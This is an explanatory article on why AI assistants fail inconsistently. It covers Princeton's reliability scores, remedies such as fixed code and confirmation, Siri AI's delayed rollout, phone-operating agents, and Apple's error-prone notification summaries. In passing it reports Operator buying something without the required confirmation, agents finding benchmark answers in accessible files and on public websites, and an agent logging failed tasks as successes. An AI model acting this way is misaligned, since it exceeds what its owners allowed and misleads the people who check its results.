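Calibration, or how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, improved a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.36, meaning its confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.5's was off by 11. Compliance with rules, such as verifying a caller's identity or refunding the correct amount, also rose sharply. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a compliance score of 0.359, meaning the model broke a rule in almost two-thirds of its runs. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page lists 0.949, or a violation in about one run in 20.

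GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions on GAIA correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 33.2%, but their outcome consistency was almost the same, at 0.60 and 0.58, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. A score of 0.60 over five runs means that two runs at the same question end differently about a quarter of the time. The models were better at repeating the kinds of action they took than the order in which they took them.

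Claude 3 Haiku has a high consistency score mostly because it fails consistently. The four most accurate models had consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87, higher than any of the other 11. "Hardly improved" therefore fairly describes the field as a whole, but a few of the best models are steadier than GPT-5.5.

The kind of task also mattered. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas open-ended web research offers many ways to go wrong. Setting a timer is more like the airline tasks in this way, which is somewhat encouraging for voice assistants. Rewording also did more harm on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the model to run a different search.

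The scores overstate how well the models tolerate faults. The test injected a fault into 20% of calls, but its published procedure retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, only about one fault in ten reached the model, or roughly 2% of all calls. Most models handled that well, but a kitchen speaker faces a harder problem when its music service is down for an hour.

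The paper has other limits. It covers two sets of tasks, one with only 26 tasks, and runs each set through a single piece of agent software. GPT-4o judged whether models broke the rules, and it makes mistakes. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, though other weightings are possible. Setting the temperature to zero may also make some models look steadier than they are in use, because a model may need a higher setting to reach its best accuracy. Before the final version, the team discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to and on public websites, so it blocked both and reported results with the fixes in place.

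The study doesn't show how often Siri or Alexa+ fails, because it didn't test consumer features, microphone input, or the speed-tuned models that Apple and Amazon use.

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two models can be equally accurate while one fails on a fixed set of tasks, which engineers can fix or block, and the other fails on different tasks each run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, since it would always succeed and could be certain every time. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

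The strength of this reply depends on the success rate. If the average is 80%, outcome consistency can be anything from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot of information. If the average is 99%, it can't be lower than 0.96. The objection is therefore nearly right for a timer that works 99 times in 100, but the reply is closer to right for the half-working features in the previous section. A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time.

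The length of task that AI can handle is another popular measure of progress, but the widely quoted time horizons from the evaluator METR only require the AI to succeed half the time. Reliability measures may become more useful as models improve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied several of the Princeton measures to five versions of OpenAI's coding agent, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and argues that a test can still show differences between agents after their accuracy has stopped rising.

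### Remedies inside the software

Engineers were building dependable systems from undependable parts long before language models existed. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes how such systems limit their reliance on any one part, such as a noisy sensor. A home assistant can limit its reliance on its language model in the same way.

The simplest way to make results steadier is to send simple commands to fixed code. For example, code can match "set a timer for ten minutes" to a pattern and start the timer without a model. This is faster and removes sampling and numerical effects from the request. The drawbacks are that the code is inflexible about phrasing, as the old Alexa was, and that the system needs a way to decide which requests take this route.

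Few published measurements of the gain exist, but we can estimate it roughly. In the spoken command example, five steps that each work 98% of the time give a success rate of about 90%. If fixed code that never fails replaced the two steps in which the model picks a function and writes the arguments, only three steps could fail, and the success rate would rise to about 94%. Failures would fall by about two-fifths, and speech recognition would account for a larger share of those that remained.

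When a request does need the model, software can check each tool call against a schema, a formal list of the functions that exist and the values they accept. This catches errors such as a brightness of 300% or a command to a lamp that doesn't exist. The check takes almost no time, but asking the model to correct a rejected call adds a round of text generation. A schema also can't catch a valid call for the wrong thing, such as a 50-minute timer when the owner asked for 15.

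A stronger check tests whether the whole plan achieves the goal. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. When an outside program checked each plan and returned the errors so GPT-4 could try again, the number rose to 88. With a trustworthy checker, only one attempt has to succeed, so the useful measure shifts from pass^k (every attempt succeeds) towards pass@k (at least one does).

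The checker has to be independent, though. When GPT-4 judged the plans itself, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Block puzzles also have exact rules, which nobody has written for a request like "make the living room cosy". GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of these effects may differ in newer models.

An assistant can also reuse plans that worked. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that splits a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into smaller jobs, like dimming the light and setting the air conditioner. It works out the commands for each job once and stores them with the settings left blank. When a later request involves a similar job, it fetches the commands and fills in the settings. The model has less to generate, so it has fewer chances to produce something different.

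Yu and colleagues gave the assistant 97 requests in a simulated home with 26 devices, then repeated the requests in different words. The share of successful tasks rose by up to 18.31% on the second pass, depending on the underlying model. With GPT-4o, average response time fell by 34.44% and cost by 25.33%. In a separate comparison, also with GPT-4o, success on the reworded requests rose by 9.87% with the memory and fell slightly without it.

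That is the best-measured gain among the remedies for home assistants, but the test favours stored plans because every request on the second pass had a counterpart on the first. Households often repeat requests, so the test isn't unrealistic, but stored plans help little with new kinds of request. They can also go out of date, for example when someone replaces the air conditioner. If the assistant stores a wrong plan, it will repeat the mistake, which raises its consistency score without helping the owner.

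The same assistant can test commands in a simulated copy of the home before sending them to the real one. If the simulation reports an error, the model revises the faulty part and tries again, for up to about three to five rounds. This catches problems that a schema misses, such as commands that are valid individually but fail in sequence. But each round takes time, and the copy has to match the real home. Yu and colleagues don't report how much of their success came from this step.

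### Remedies that involve the user

Software can't detect some mistakes because only the owner knows what the request meant. When Yu and colleagues' assistant was told "If there's no one at home, save energy", it turned off the appliances and also added a command for the door lock. Some owners would want the door locked, but others would be locked out. Across the four models in the study, 8% to 22% of first-pass tasks included commands that weren't in the reference answer.

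An assistant that asks for confirmation, such as "Turn off the appliances and lock the front door?", lets the owner correct a misunderstanding before it takes effect. To limit interruptions, Yu and colleagues' design has a single review at the end instead of a question at every step. They switched the review off for their accuracy tests, so its effect on the success rate is unknown.

If every request needs confirmation, someone who makes 70 requests a week with a 95% success rate would answer 70 questions to catch three or four mistakes, and would probably soon start saying yes without listening. Confirmation therefore makes more sense for purchases, messages and door locks than for lamps. It also has to be part of the fixed code, because a model that controls when confirmation happens can skip it. Rabanser and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on its owner's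 behalf, made a purchase in 2025 without the confirmation it was supposed to get.

An assistant could save most of those questions by asking, or declining to act, only when it is unsure. This works only if its confidence is lower on the tasks it fails than on those it completes, which calibration doesn't guarantee. An assistant that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide when to ask or decline.

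Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability separately and found much less progress. In pairs of airline tasks where GPT-5.2 completed one and failed the other, its confidence was higher for the completed task only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the airline tasks, declining the least confident cases helped most models no more than declining at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. On GAIA, however, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by leaving out their least confident answers.

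Even when declining works, the assistant will also turn down some requests it would have handled correctly. Asking the model for a confidence rating adds another round of generation, and the Princeton team asked only after the task was finished, which would be too late to stop an assistant from switching off a freezer by mistake. A vendor might do better with signals from outside the model, such as two lamps having similar names or a speech recogniser rating "fifteen" and "fifty" as about equally likely.

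Undo makes failures easier to correct but doesn't change how often requests succeed. If the wrong light goes off, saying "undo that" should turn it back on without the owner having to name the lamp, and successful requests take no longer than before. Developers have to record the previous state of every device, which is easy for a lamp and harder for an automation that changed six things over an evening. Undo may come too late for a sent message if someone has already read it, and it can't help with a missed alarm because there is no action to reverse.

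Few reports show gains from undo in home assistants, and equally few show gains from fixed code. For agents that carry out long tasks, Rabanser and colleagues list snapshots and rollback among the open research questions, because an agent's state includes its plans and inferences as well as the data it has changed. Restoring only the data could leave the agent acting on a plan that no longer fits.

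## Assistants that act across a phone's apps: Siri from the 2024 demonstration to the 2026 release

Most requests to a kitchen speaker, such as "Set a timer for ten minutes," contain all the information the assistant needs. But the question "When does my mother's flight land?" leaves out the airline, the flight number and the date. Those details are probably somewhere on the phone, perhaps in an airline's email or a text from the mother, and the assistant has to find them before it can answer.

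### How an assistant answers a personal question

The assistant first has to identify "my mother", usually from the contacts. This can fail if the phone hasn't connected a person to a name or a face. In September 2026, Pogue asked the new Siri for the photo of himself with Tim Cook, but it didn't find one, probably because he had never labelled Cook in his photo library. It did find photos of Pogue at Apple Park.

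Next, the assistant searches mail and messages. Apple's phones keep a semantic index, a catalogue that lets software search by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for a flight can find a text that says only "I get into Heathrow at six". According to iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, some of the new Siri's features don't work until the phone has built at least part of the index.

Siri seems to have more difficulty finding older items. Federico Viticci tried a test version for a month and described it in July 2026 in MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*. Siri found recent texts reliably but struggled with earlier ones. When he asked when his team had taken time off the previous summer, Siri missed the email with the dates. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work found the dates in a minute.

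A search can also return several matches. The mother may have flown last year too, or the airline may have sent a second email after she changed her booking. If the assistant picks the wrong match, its reply will sound just as confident as a correct reply. One of Viticci's queries returned stale details of a trip he had taken the week before.

Some questions depend on what is on the screen. If the owner is looking at the itinerary and asks "When does this land?", the assistant has to read the screen to work out what "this" means. Persaud opened an email with her holiday booking and asked about the transfer from the airport. Siri identified the trip and found a group chat in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free.

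To get information from an app or do something in it, Siri needs functions provided by the app's developer, which Apple calls App Intents. It calls these functions to create a note, for example, or list the tasks in a project. Siri can't do much with an app that has no suitable functions, and the ones that exist don't always work. Viticci used Siri to create a note within seconds in Drafts, whose developer had added early support. But when he asked for the notes in a folder of Apple's own notes app, he got an empty list.

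Finally, the airline's email gives only the scheduled landing time, so the assistant has to look up the flight in a live service to account for a delay. When Pogue asked his watch about his own flight, Siri gave the scheduled departure. That was enough for someone still packing, but it wouldn't help someone driving to meet a delayed plane. An answer can also be correct but useless. When Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind, Siri sent him to a vending machine inside a locked government building.

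A demonstration avoids many of these problems. The presenter knows what is in the mailbox, has tried the wording and has chosen apps with working functions. Users phrase requests in their own words, have years of old mail and install apps that the assistant's engineers may never have tried, so nobody can test all the combinations.

When Jones repeated Apple's keynote demonstrations for Cult of Mac, a request for one of a singer's new singles worked on a Mac but took longer than expected. In Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, Nick Heer repeated a set of requests that he had last tried in 2018. The old Siri had always stumbled over the last part of "a romantic place for Italian food near my office", and the new one handled it flawlessly. Both tests show that Siri can do these things outside Apple's own videos, but they are weaker evidence about requests that nobody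 has demonstrated.

### From the demonstration to the delay

Apple announced its version of such an assistant in June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features. A year later it still hadn't arrived, and Craig Federighi, the company's head of software engineering, told two technology editors why. Ulanoff (2025) quotes him in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. To illustrate the missing ability, Federighi described asking Siri for the podcast that "Joz" had sent. Siri would find it in a message or an email, and then perhaps act on it.

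Federighi said Apple had been working on two versions of the software's overall design. The first was already running inside the company before the 2024 conference, and Apple used it to make the videos it showed there. He and his colleagues were confident they could release it by December, or by spring 2025 at the latest. They spent the following months connecting it to more app functions and improving its search, but the quality remained too low.

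Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy announced the delay on 7 March 2025, in the statement that TidBITS reprinted. She also listed what Apple had added to Siri in the previous six months, including typed requests, knowledge of Apple's products and a link to ChatGPT. None of these involves searching the owner's mail or working across several apps.

The figure of two-thirds to 80% became public the following week, when Bloomberg reported on an internal Apple meeting. Tom's Guide summarises the report in *Siri 2.0 features reportedly only working ‘two-thirds to 80% of the time’*. Robby Walker, a senior director, called the situation "ugly", but the software could already find his driver's licence number, pick out photos of a particular child, and insert content into an email and add recipients. Walker said competitors might have launched features in that state or worse, and warned that other projects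 at Apple might now take priority.

The figure is useful but rough. Neither the list of requests nor the number of attempts is public, and the range could reflect different features or different rounds of testing. The range is at least plausible for a system that has to complete several steps. If a request needs five steps and each works 92% of the time, all five succeed about 66% of the time. At 95% each, they all succeed about 77% of the time. The engineers responsible for each part could therefore have seen fairly good results even though the whole system failed far too often.

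Critics doubted that the demonstration had been real. Tom's Guide thought the delay suggested "little more than a concept video", and Thurrott called the 2024 announcements "vaporware and lies". Apple has insisted that the software worked. According to *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025), Apple built the demonstrations with version one and needed version two to give customers the complete product.

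Apple's account could be true even though things went badly afterwards. Suppose each request works 70% of the time and a video shows three in a row. All three will succeed in about one take in three, so a film crew would need about three takes on average. The demonstration is therefore evidence that Siri could do the tasks, but people who saw it couldn't judge how reliably. Apple then advertised the features as if they were coming soon, which led to an advertising ruling and a $250 million settlement.

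Version two built on version one. Federighi described the first version as roughly half of the second, and said the new design extended the same approach across all of Siri. He didn't explain in technical terms why the first version had stalled. His description suggests that newer software handled some requests while the old Siri handled the rest, so some failures may have occurred where the two connected. Apple also had version two running by June 2025, but Federighi refused to demonstrate it or give a release date until it worked well enough.

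### What Apple rebuilt

Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June 2026 and immediately opened it to developers through a waiting list. It released Siri AI to the public in mid-September with iOS 27, the new version of the iPhone's operating system, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). The officially supported language at launch was English.

Apple runs two of its five new models on the device. The larger one doesn't fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in the slower storage that also holds photos and apps. For each request, a small part of the model selects the sections that seem most useful and loads only those. Many large models make a new selection for every piece of text they produce, but a phone's storage is too slow for that. The larger model runs only on Apple's most capable chips, so two people with the same version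 of iOS may get different results.

The other three models, including one that makes and edits images, run in data centres. The strongest handles tasks that need a series of tool calls, so it could well handle the question about the flight. Apple calls the system Private Cloud Compute and promises that it never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple.

Google signed a multi-year agreement with Apple in January 2026, helped build the models behind Siri AI, and hosts the strongest one on Nvidia chips in its own data centres. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, described the models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", Google's own model. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and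 AFM Core Advanced* adds that Apple trained the server models on its own data and then refined them with data from Google's best models.

The new models are clearly better than the ones they replaced. Apple's graders preferred the main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. The strongest model raised satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%. But these figures don't show how often the answers were right, and Apple hasn't published a new figure to compare with the earlier range of two-thirds to 80%.

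### What reviewers found in 2026

Siri's ability to find things has impressed reviewers most. At a hotel desk, Pogue asked for his loyalty number and got it. He also asked for the name of a barbecue restaurant he had once visited in Austin, and Siri identified it from his photos. podfeet asked when an order would arrive and got the collection date, the 15-minute time slot and a link to the email. When she phoned a hotel in Las Vegas, her confirmation number appeared on the screen before anyone answered.

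Personal context, Apple's term for using information about the owner, seems to have improved a lot over the summer. Viticci wrote in July that it had "literally never worked" for him, but by September he counted it among the product's three great advantages. Some of the difference may be due to what people keep on their phones, however, since others had good results with the June version. For example, OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI and so far it actually works* describes asking when to leave for the airport and getting a helpful answer from mail and calendar data.

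The record is more mixed when Siri has to carry out a task. In June, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman got Siri to move an appointment by naming only the person he was meeting, according to RedShark News. The OODA Loop reviewer had Siri copy a list of events from an email into the calendar. Pogue told it to send the photo on his screen to his wife, and it did.

Siri had more trouble with requests for two actions at once, at least in the test versions. One user in *Siri AI's data sources testing and discovery thread* asked it to turn off the lights and turn on the phone's torch. Siri carried out only the first action, whichever order the user put them in. When Viticci asked it to fetch his latest screenshot and put a frame around it, Siri chose an older screenshot and then couldn't add the frame.

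Siri also behaves differently from one attempt to the next. In the forum thread, a request for a website's password opened the right app only half the time. Viticci asked for the latest single by Phoebe Bridgers and got the right answer by voice, but a two-year-old record when he typed. Those reports are from the summer, but podfeet had similar problems in late October. On walks she often asks for a reminder to look something up when she gets home. Siri usually creates it, but sometimes tells her to unlock her iPhone first, even though she is wearing an unlocked watch, and she can't find a pattern.

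Some requests get no useful reply. In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, users of the test version report an error message when they asked for the date of the next Friday the 13th. Viticci often saw "Uh oh, something went wrong", mostly when Siri took longer to process a request, and he suspected the larger server model was the cause. Persaud was still having trouble in November. Siri would show that it was listening, take her question and go silent, not every time but often enough to be a trend. Her phone also tended to answer when she was speaking to her watch.

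When Viticci asked for his overdue reminders, Siri cut the list short, apologised when he objected, and then cut it short again. An incomplete answer is harder to notice than no answer, and someone who didn't already know what was on the list could easily have missed a deadline.

Simple commands have become slower for some people. When podfeet nears her house, she tells her watch to open the garage door. The old Siri opened it within a few seconds, while the new one takes 5 to 10 seconds just to send the command. Some Alexa+ users have the same complaint.

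No one seems to have published a proper success rate for the released version. Pogue's 125 tests come closest. Snell describes the results as including "a few failures", mainly where Siri needs to connect to more apps, such as Health. If "a few" means fewer than a dozen, the success rate was above 90%. That would be far better than Alexa+, which completed half its tasks in an earlier test, though the tasks were different.

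Pogue's log, which runs from 7 pm on a Wednesday to 8 pm the next day, describes 14 requests, two of which clearly failed. A sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 98%. He also chose a hectic day to show the assistant's potential.

### Agents that tap through apps

Siri depends on the functions that app developers provide. The alternative is an agent that operates the phone as a person would. It reads the screen, chooses what to tap or type, does it, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as finished. In principle, such an agent can use any app, even one whose developer has provided no functions for it.

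Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, tested how well AI agents carry out ordinary phone tasks. Their benchmark, DailyDroid, has an easy, a medium and a hard task for each of 25 Android apps, including Clock, Maps, Spotify and Instagram. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, through the same agent software on a simulated phone. Each model tried all 75 tasks twice, once with only a text description of the screen and once with a screenshot as well, for 300 runs in total. The agent could take at most ten steps per run.

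| Model and input | Tasks completed (of 75) | System failures | Agent failures | Average time per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text only | 20 (26.7%) | 32 | 23 | 142 seconds |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 24 (32.0%) | 32 | 19 | 145 seconds |
| o4-mini, text only | 22 (29.3%) | 29 | 24 | 205 seconds |
| o4-mini, text and screenshots | 25 (33.3%) | 30 | 20 | 220 seconds |

About 40% of runs ended in system failures, meaning the agent couldn't access the screen properly or carry out an action. Most often, the software failed to retrieve the list of buttons and text fields. Screenshots didn't solve this, because the agent could see a button but still couldn't press it. Even a model that made no mistakes would have completed only about 60% of the tasks with that software.

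The remaining failures came more from the agent's decisions. It mixed up the fields for a surname and a phone number, and it often failed to press the final send button. The reasoning model made fewer wrong predictions than GPT-4o, 10 in 150 runs against 17. But it ran out of steps 10 times, while GPT-4o did so once, so a higher step limit might have helped it. The agent also sometimes recorded a failed task as a success, and Zhang and colleagues had to check the results by hand.

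In one failed task, setting a timer for 25 minutes, the agent kept entering the 5 before the 2. An assistant with access to the clock's functions can skip the number pad and make a tool call with the value 25. It could still send the wrong number, but it has fewer chances to make a mistake. The tool call is also much faster, since even the quickest combination in the test took about 22 seconds per step.

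Screenshots raised the success rate by about five percentage points overall, but each task was attempted only once, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Screenshots also made a completed task about 25 times as expensive. With GPT-4o, the average cost rose from 9 cents to $2.46.

Both models were old by the time the results came out, so newer ones should do better on the same tasks. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested more recent models on iPhone tasks that depend on the owner's personal information, with a limit of 50 steps. Using screenshots alone, the leading commercial models completed between 20% and 29% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 28% in about half as many steps per task. The stronger models improved when they also received a structured description of the screen. These tasks are different and probably harder, so the scores don't mean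 that agents have failed to improve since GPT-4o. They do suggest that even 2026 models have difficulty finding personal information when they have to search through apps for it. Labs have released stronger models since then.

In China, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has already put such an agent on a prototype phone from ZTE's Nubia brand. It gave the agent, its Doubao assistant, special access to read the screen and operate apps. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used apps soon restricted the assistant, and that ByteDance had to scale back what it could do amid concerns about security and privacy. An agent that reads the screen may see private messages or bank details unrelated to the request. App companies can block an agent even if it works well, just as they can decline to provide the functions that Siri needs.

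## Automatic summaries of notifications, messages and mail

Some phones can summarise notifications automatically. An iPhone with the feature switched on replaces a stack of alerts from one app with a one-line summary on the lock screen. It also summarises group chats and emails. Apple's version is the best documented, because the company has published how it built the feature and how its own staff rated the results.

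### From several notifications to one line

The phone gathers the text of the waiting notifications and passes it to a language model with an instruction. For a news app, that text is the headline in each alert, not the full article. Users found some of Apple's instructions in a test version of its Mac software in July 2024. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reprints one for messages, in which Apple set "a 10 word limit", asked for clauses instead of full sentences and told the model not to answer questions in the messages. Other summaries could be up to 20 words or three sentences long. For a stack of notifications, Apple asked for names, places and dates, and a focus on their common topic. The released version may have used different wording.

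The model has to be small because it shares the phone's memory with everything else running. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, lists its size as about 2.7 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up about 5.5 gigabytes. Apple compressed them to an average of 3.7 bits, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes in total, by replacing most parameters with the closest of 16 shared values. The phone stores only which of the 16 applies, which takes 4 bits per parameter. Some parts of the model use only four shared values, so each parameter there takes 2 bits.

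This rounding caused what Apple calls a "moderate level of quality loss". Apple recovered most of the lost quality with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's output. It then trained further adapters for particular features, including summaries. Apple (2024) measured a speed of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on an iPhone 15 Pro, so a ten-word line takes roughly half a second.

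To train the summary adapter, Apple had its larger server model write example summaries, then used automatic filters to discard about nine in ten. One filter checked whether a summary followed from the original text. Unlike the server model, the small model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a message instead of summarising them, so Apple added training examples to reduce this. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the small model scored 61.4% and the server model 75.4%, so moving the work onto the phone means using a less capable model, even when the compression goes well.

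### How one line goes wrong

In this invented example, a family chat has three unread messages. Priya writes, "Dad isn't leaving hospital today after all." Leo complains, "that hike nearly killed me." Priya then writes, "Sam told Jo he'd have to bring the car." A faulty ten-word summary might read, "Dad nearly killed on hike, leaves hospital; Jo bringing car."

Nearly every word of that line comes from the messages, but none of it is reliable. It makes Leo's hike the cause of the father's illness, a mistake that an instruction to find the common topic may encourage. It presents Leo's exaggeration as a real injury. It drops the "isn't" and still reads fluently. "He" could mean either Sam or Jo, and a careful summary would keep that open or leave out the car, but a model picking likely words under a tight limit may just pick one of them.

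People in the chat would probably spot some of these mistakes, since they know how Leo talks. Readers of a news headline have less context to help them notice errors.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple launched its notification summaries in October 2024 and brought them to the UK in December. Within days, some iPhone owners received a summary of three BBC alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who is accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

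Other errors resemble those in the family chat. A screenshot that the BBC could not verify shows a November summary of New York Times alerts that included "Netanyahu arrested", though the story was about an arrest warrant. Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a summary on Nick Heer's own phone that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer". ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* describes a summary of a BBC Sport alert which said that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay, though the story was about a different player. Nadal is Spanish, so the model seems to have kept the real player's nationality and attached a more famous name. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports a summary that named Luke Littler the winner of a darts final that hadn't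 started.

In December, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked Apple to remove the feature (MacRumors, *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, 2024). In January, the BBC pressed for an urgent fix. Owners could report bad summaries from their phones, but Apple had not disclosed how many did, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025). Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when text was a summary. Critics thought this was far too little, since the false claims would still appear beside a news organisation's logo.

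On 16 January 2025, under pressure, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, and later did so for everyone. It put summaries for other apps in italics, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. TechRadar's *No more fake news* reports that users could also now turn off summaries for individual apps, on a settings page with the notice "Summaries may contain errors".

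News summaries came back in iOS 26, first in test versions in the summer of 2025. Users now choose which of three groups of apps to summarise: news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* reports that users who choose news see a red warning that summarising may change the meaning of headlines and that they should verify the information. Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26* reports that Apple said it had improved the summaries themselves, but Apple gave no figures. The blogger Rafael (2026) noted that the feature was still labelled a beta in May 2026.

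### What Apple's own graders found

Apple had already measured the quality of its summaries. It sampled 750 responses for each of three uses, choosing texts to resemble what people receive. The graders were full-time Apple employees with a degree in a writing-related subject and special training. They scored each summary on readability, completeness, faithfulness to the original, compliance with the required format, and harmfulness. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if it was poor on any one.

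| Text summarised | Good | Neither | Poor | Poor, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 74.9% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Messages | 63.0% | 21.1% | 15.9% | 18.3% |
| Email | 71.3% | 21.5% | 7.2% | 4.5% |

Apple's model, helped by an adapter trained for exactly these specifications, summarized notifications and messages better than Google's Gemma-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters. However, Apple's model produced more poor summaries of email. Messages were hardest for both models, perhaps because people write to friends in fragments and jokes.

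Suppose someone gets 60 notifications a day and the phone turns them into 20 summaries. At Apple's rate, an average of two summaries a day would be poor, or 14 a week, and about one day in eight would have none. If all 20 were summaries of messages, about 22 a week would be poor.

A summary can be poor without being false, for example if it is clumsy or leaves out the main point. Apple's graders scored faithfulness separately, but the company published only the combined ratings, so the share of false summaries is unknown. If one in ten of the poor summaries were false, someone who gets 20 notification summaries a day would see a false one about every five days.

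Even a much lower rate would cause trouble for publishers. An error that occurs once in 10,000 summaries has only a 7% chance of turning up in a sample of 750. But if ten million people each got one news summary a day, 1,000 of them would get a false headline. So Apple's ratings could be accurate and Apple could still have had little warning of the Mangione alert. Apple did know about the general problem, and wrote in 2024 that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

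Those ratings are more than two years old, and the model has changed since. When Apple presented its latest models in June 2026, it gave feature-specific results for voices and dictation but not for notification summaries.

### Independent tests

The largest outside test of Apple's model is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. The group built its own app with Apple's developer software, which gives access to the model at the core of Apple Intelligence, and looked for details that the model added or dropped.

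For one experiment, researchers wrote more than 70,000 short texts for a model to summarize. Each text mentioned two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and then used a "he" or "she" that could refer to either. In 77% of the summaries, the model assigned the pronoun to one of the two people. Of those assignments, 67% followed gender stereotypes, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

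In another 900 ambiguous texts, on subjects such as disability, religion and sexual orientation, the model invented a link in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links matched a stereotype. In an example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the text doesn't identify which of two clients tested positive, and the model assigned the result to the gay client.

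AI Forensics also wrote 200 news stories in four versions, changing only the main character's ethnicity, and summarised each version ten times. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Even if all the summaries were accurate, they show that what the model includes depends on the character's ethnicity.

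The 77% and the 15% come from deliberately ambiguous texts, so they are not error rates for ordinary notifications. AppleInsider considers this the study's biggest flaw, since real messages may rarely be so unclear. Apple's summary feature also has its own instructions and adapter, which could make it better or worse than the model in the test app. Still, small size alone can't explain Apple's result, because Google's Gemma3-1B has a third as many parameters and invented links in only 6% of the same social scenarios. Neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder quoted a response from Apple.

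Large models can also broaden the conclusions of the texts they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for changes such as turning a result about some patients into a claim about patients in general, putting a past finding into the present tense, or turning a finding into advice. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them.

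Asking for accuracy made the results worse. ChatGPT-4o's total rose from 65 to 80 when it was told to avoid inaccuracies, and across the models tested with both instructions, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. This matters because vendors sometimes rely on such instructions. For example, Apple's instructions for drafting email replies included "Do not hallucinate."

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, helped more, lowering the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting. This result gives some support to Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, who had objected to Apple's summaries by saying that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice".

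Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict standard, under which a summary in the present tense counts as broader than the original even when readers would understand both the same way. Headlines normally use the present tense. Their comparison with human writers is more informative because it applies the same standard to both. For 100 medical articles, the models' odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of experts writing for a medical journal's digest. Models also differed widely, and Claude's summaries were not statistically significantly broader than the originals.

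The models in that study are old, but newer ones haven't closed the gap with people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared five leading models with human writers and found that the human summaries were better. Their advantage grew when the researchers used newly written summaries that the models couldn't have seen in training. Models are known to drop qualifiers, so *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect such errors, used this failure to create difficult test texts. In one example, a model may shorten a 12% rise among retail customers in one region in one quarter to a 12% rise.

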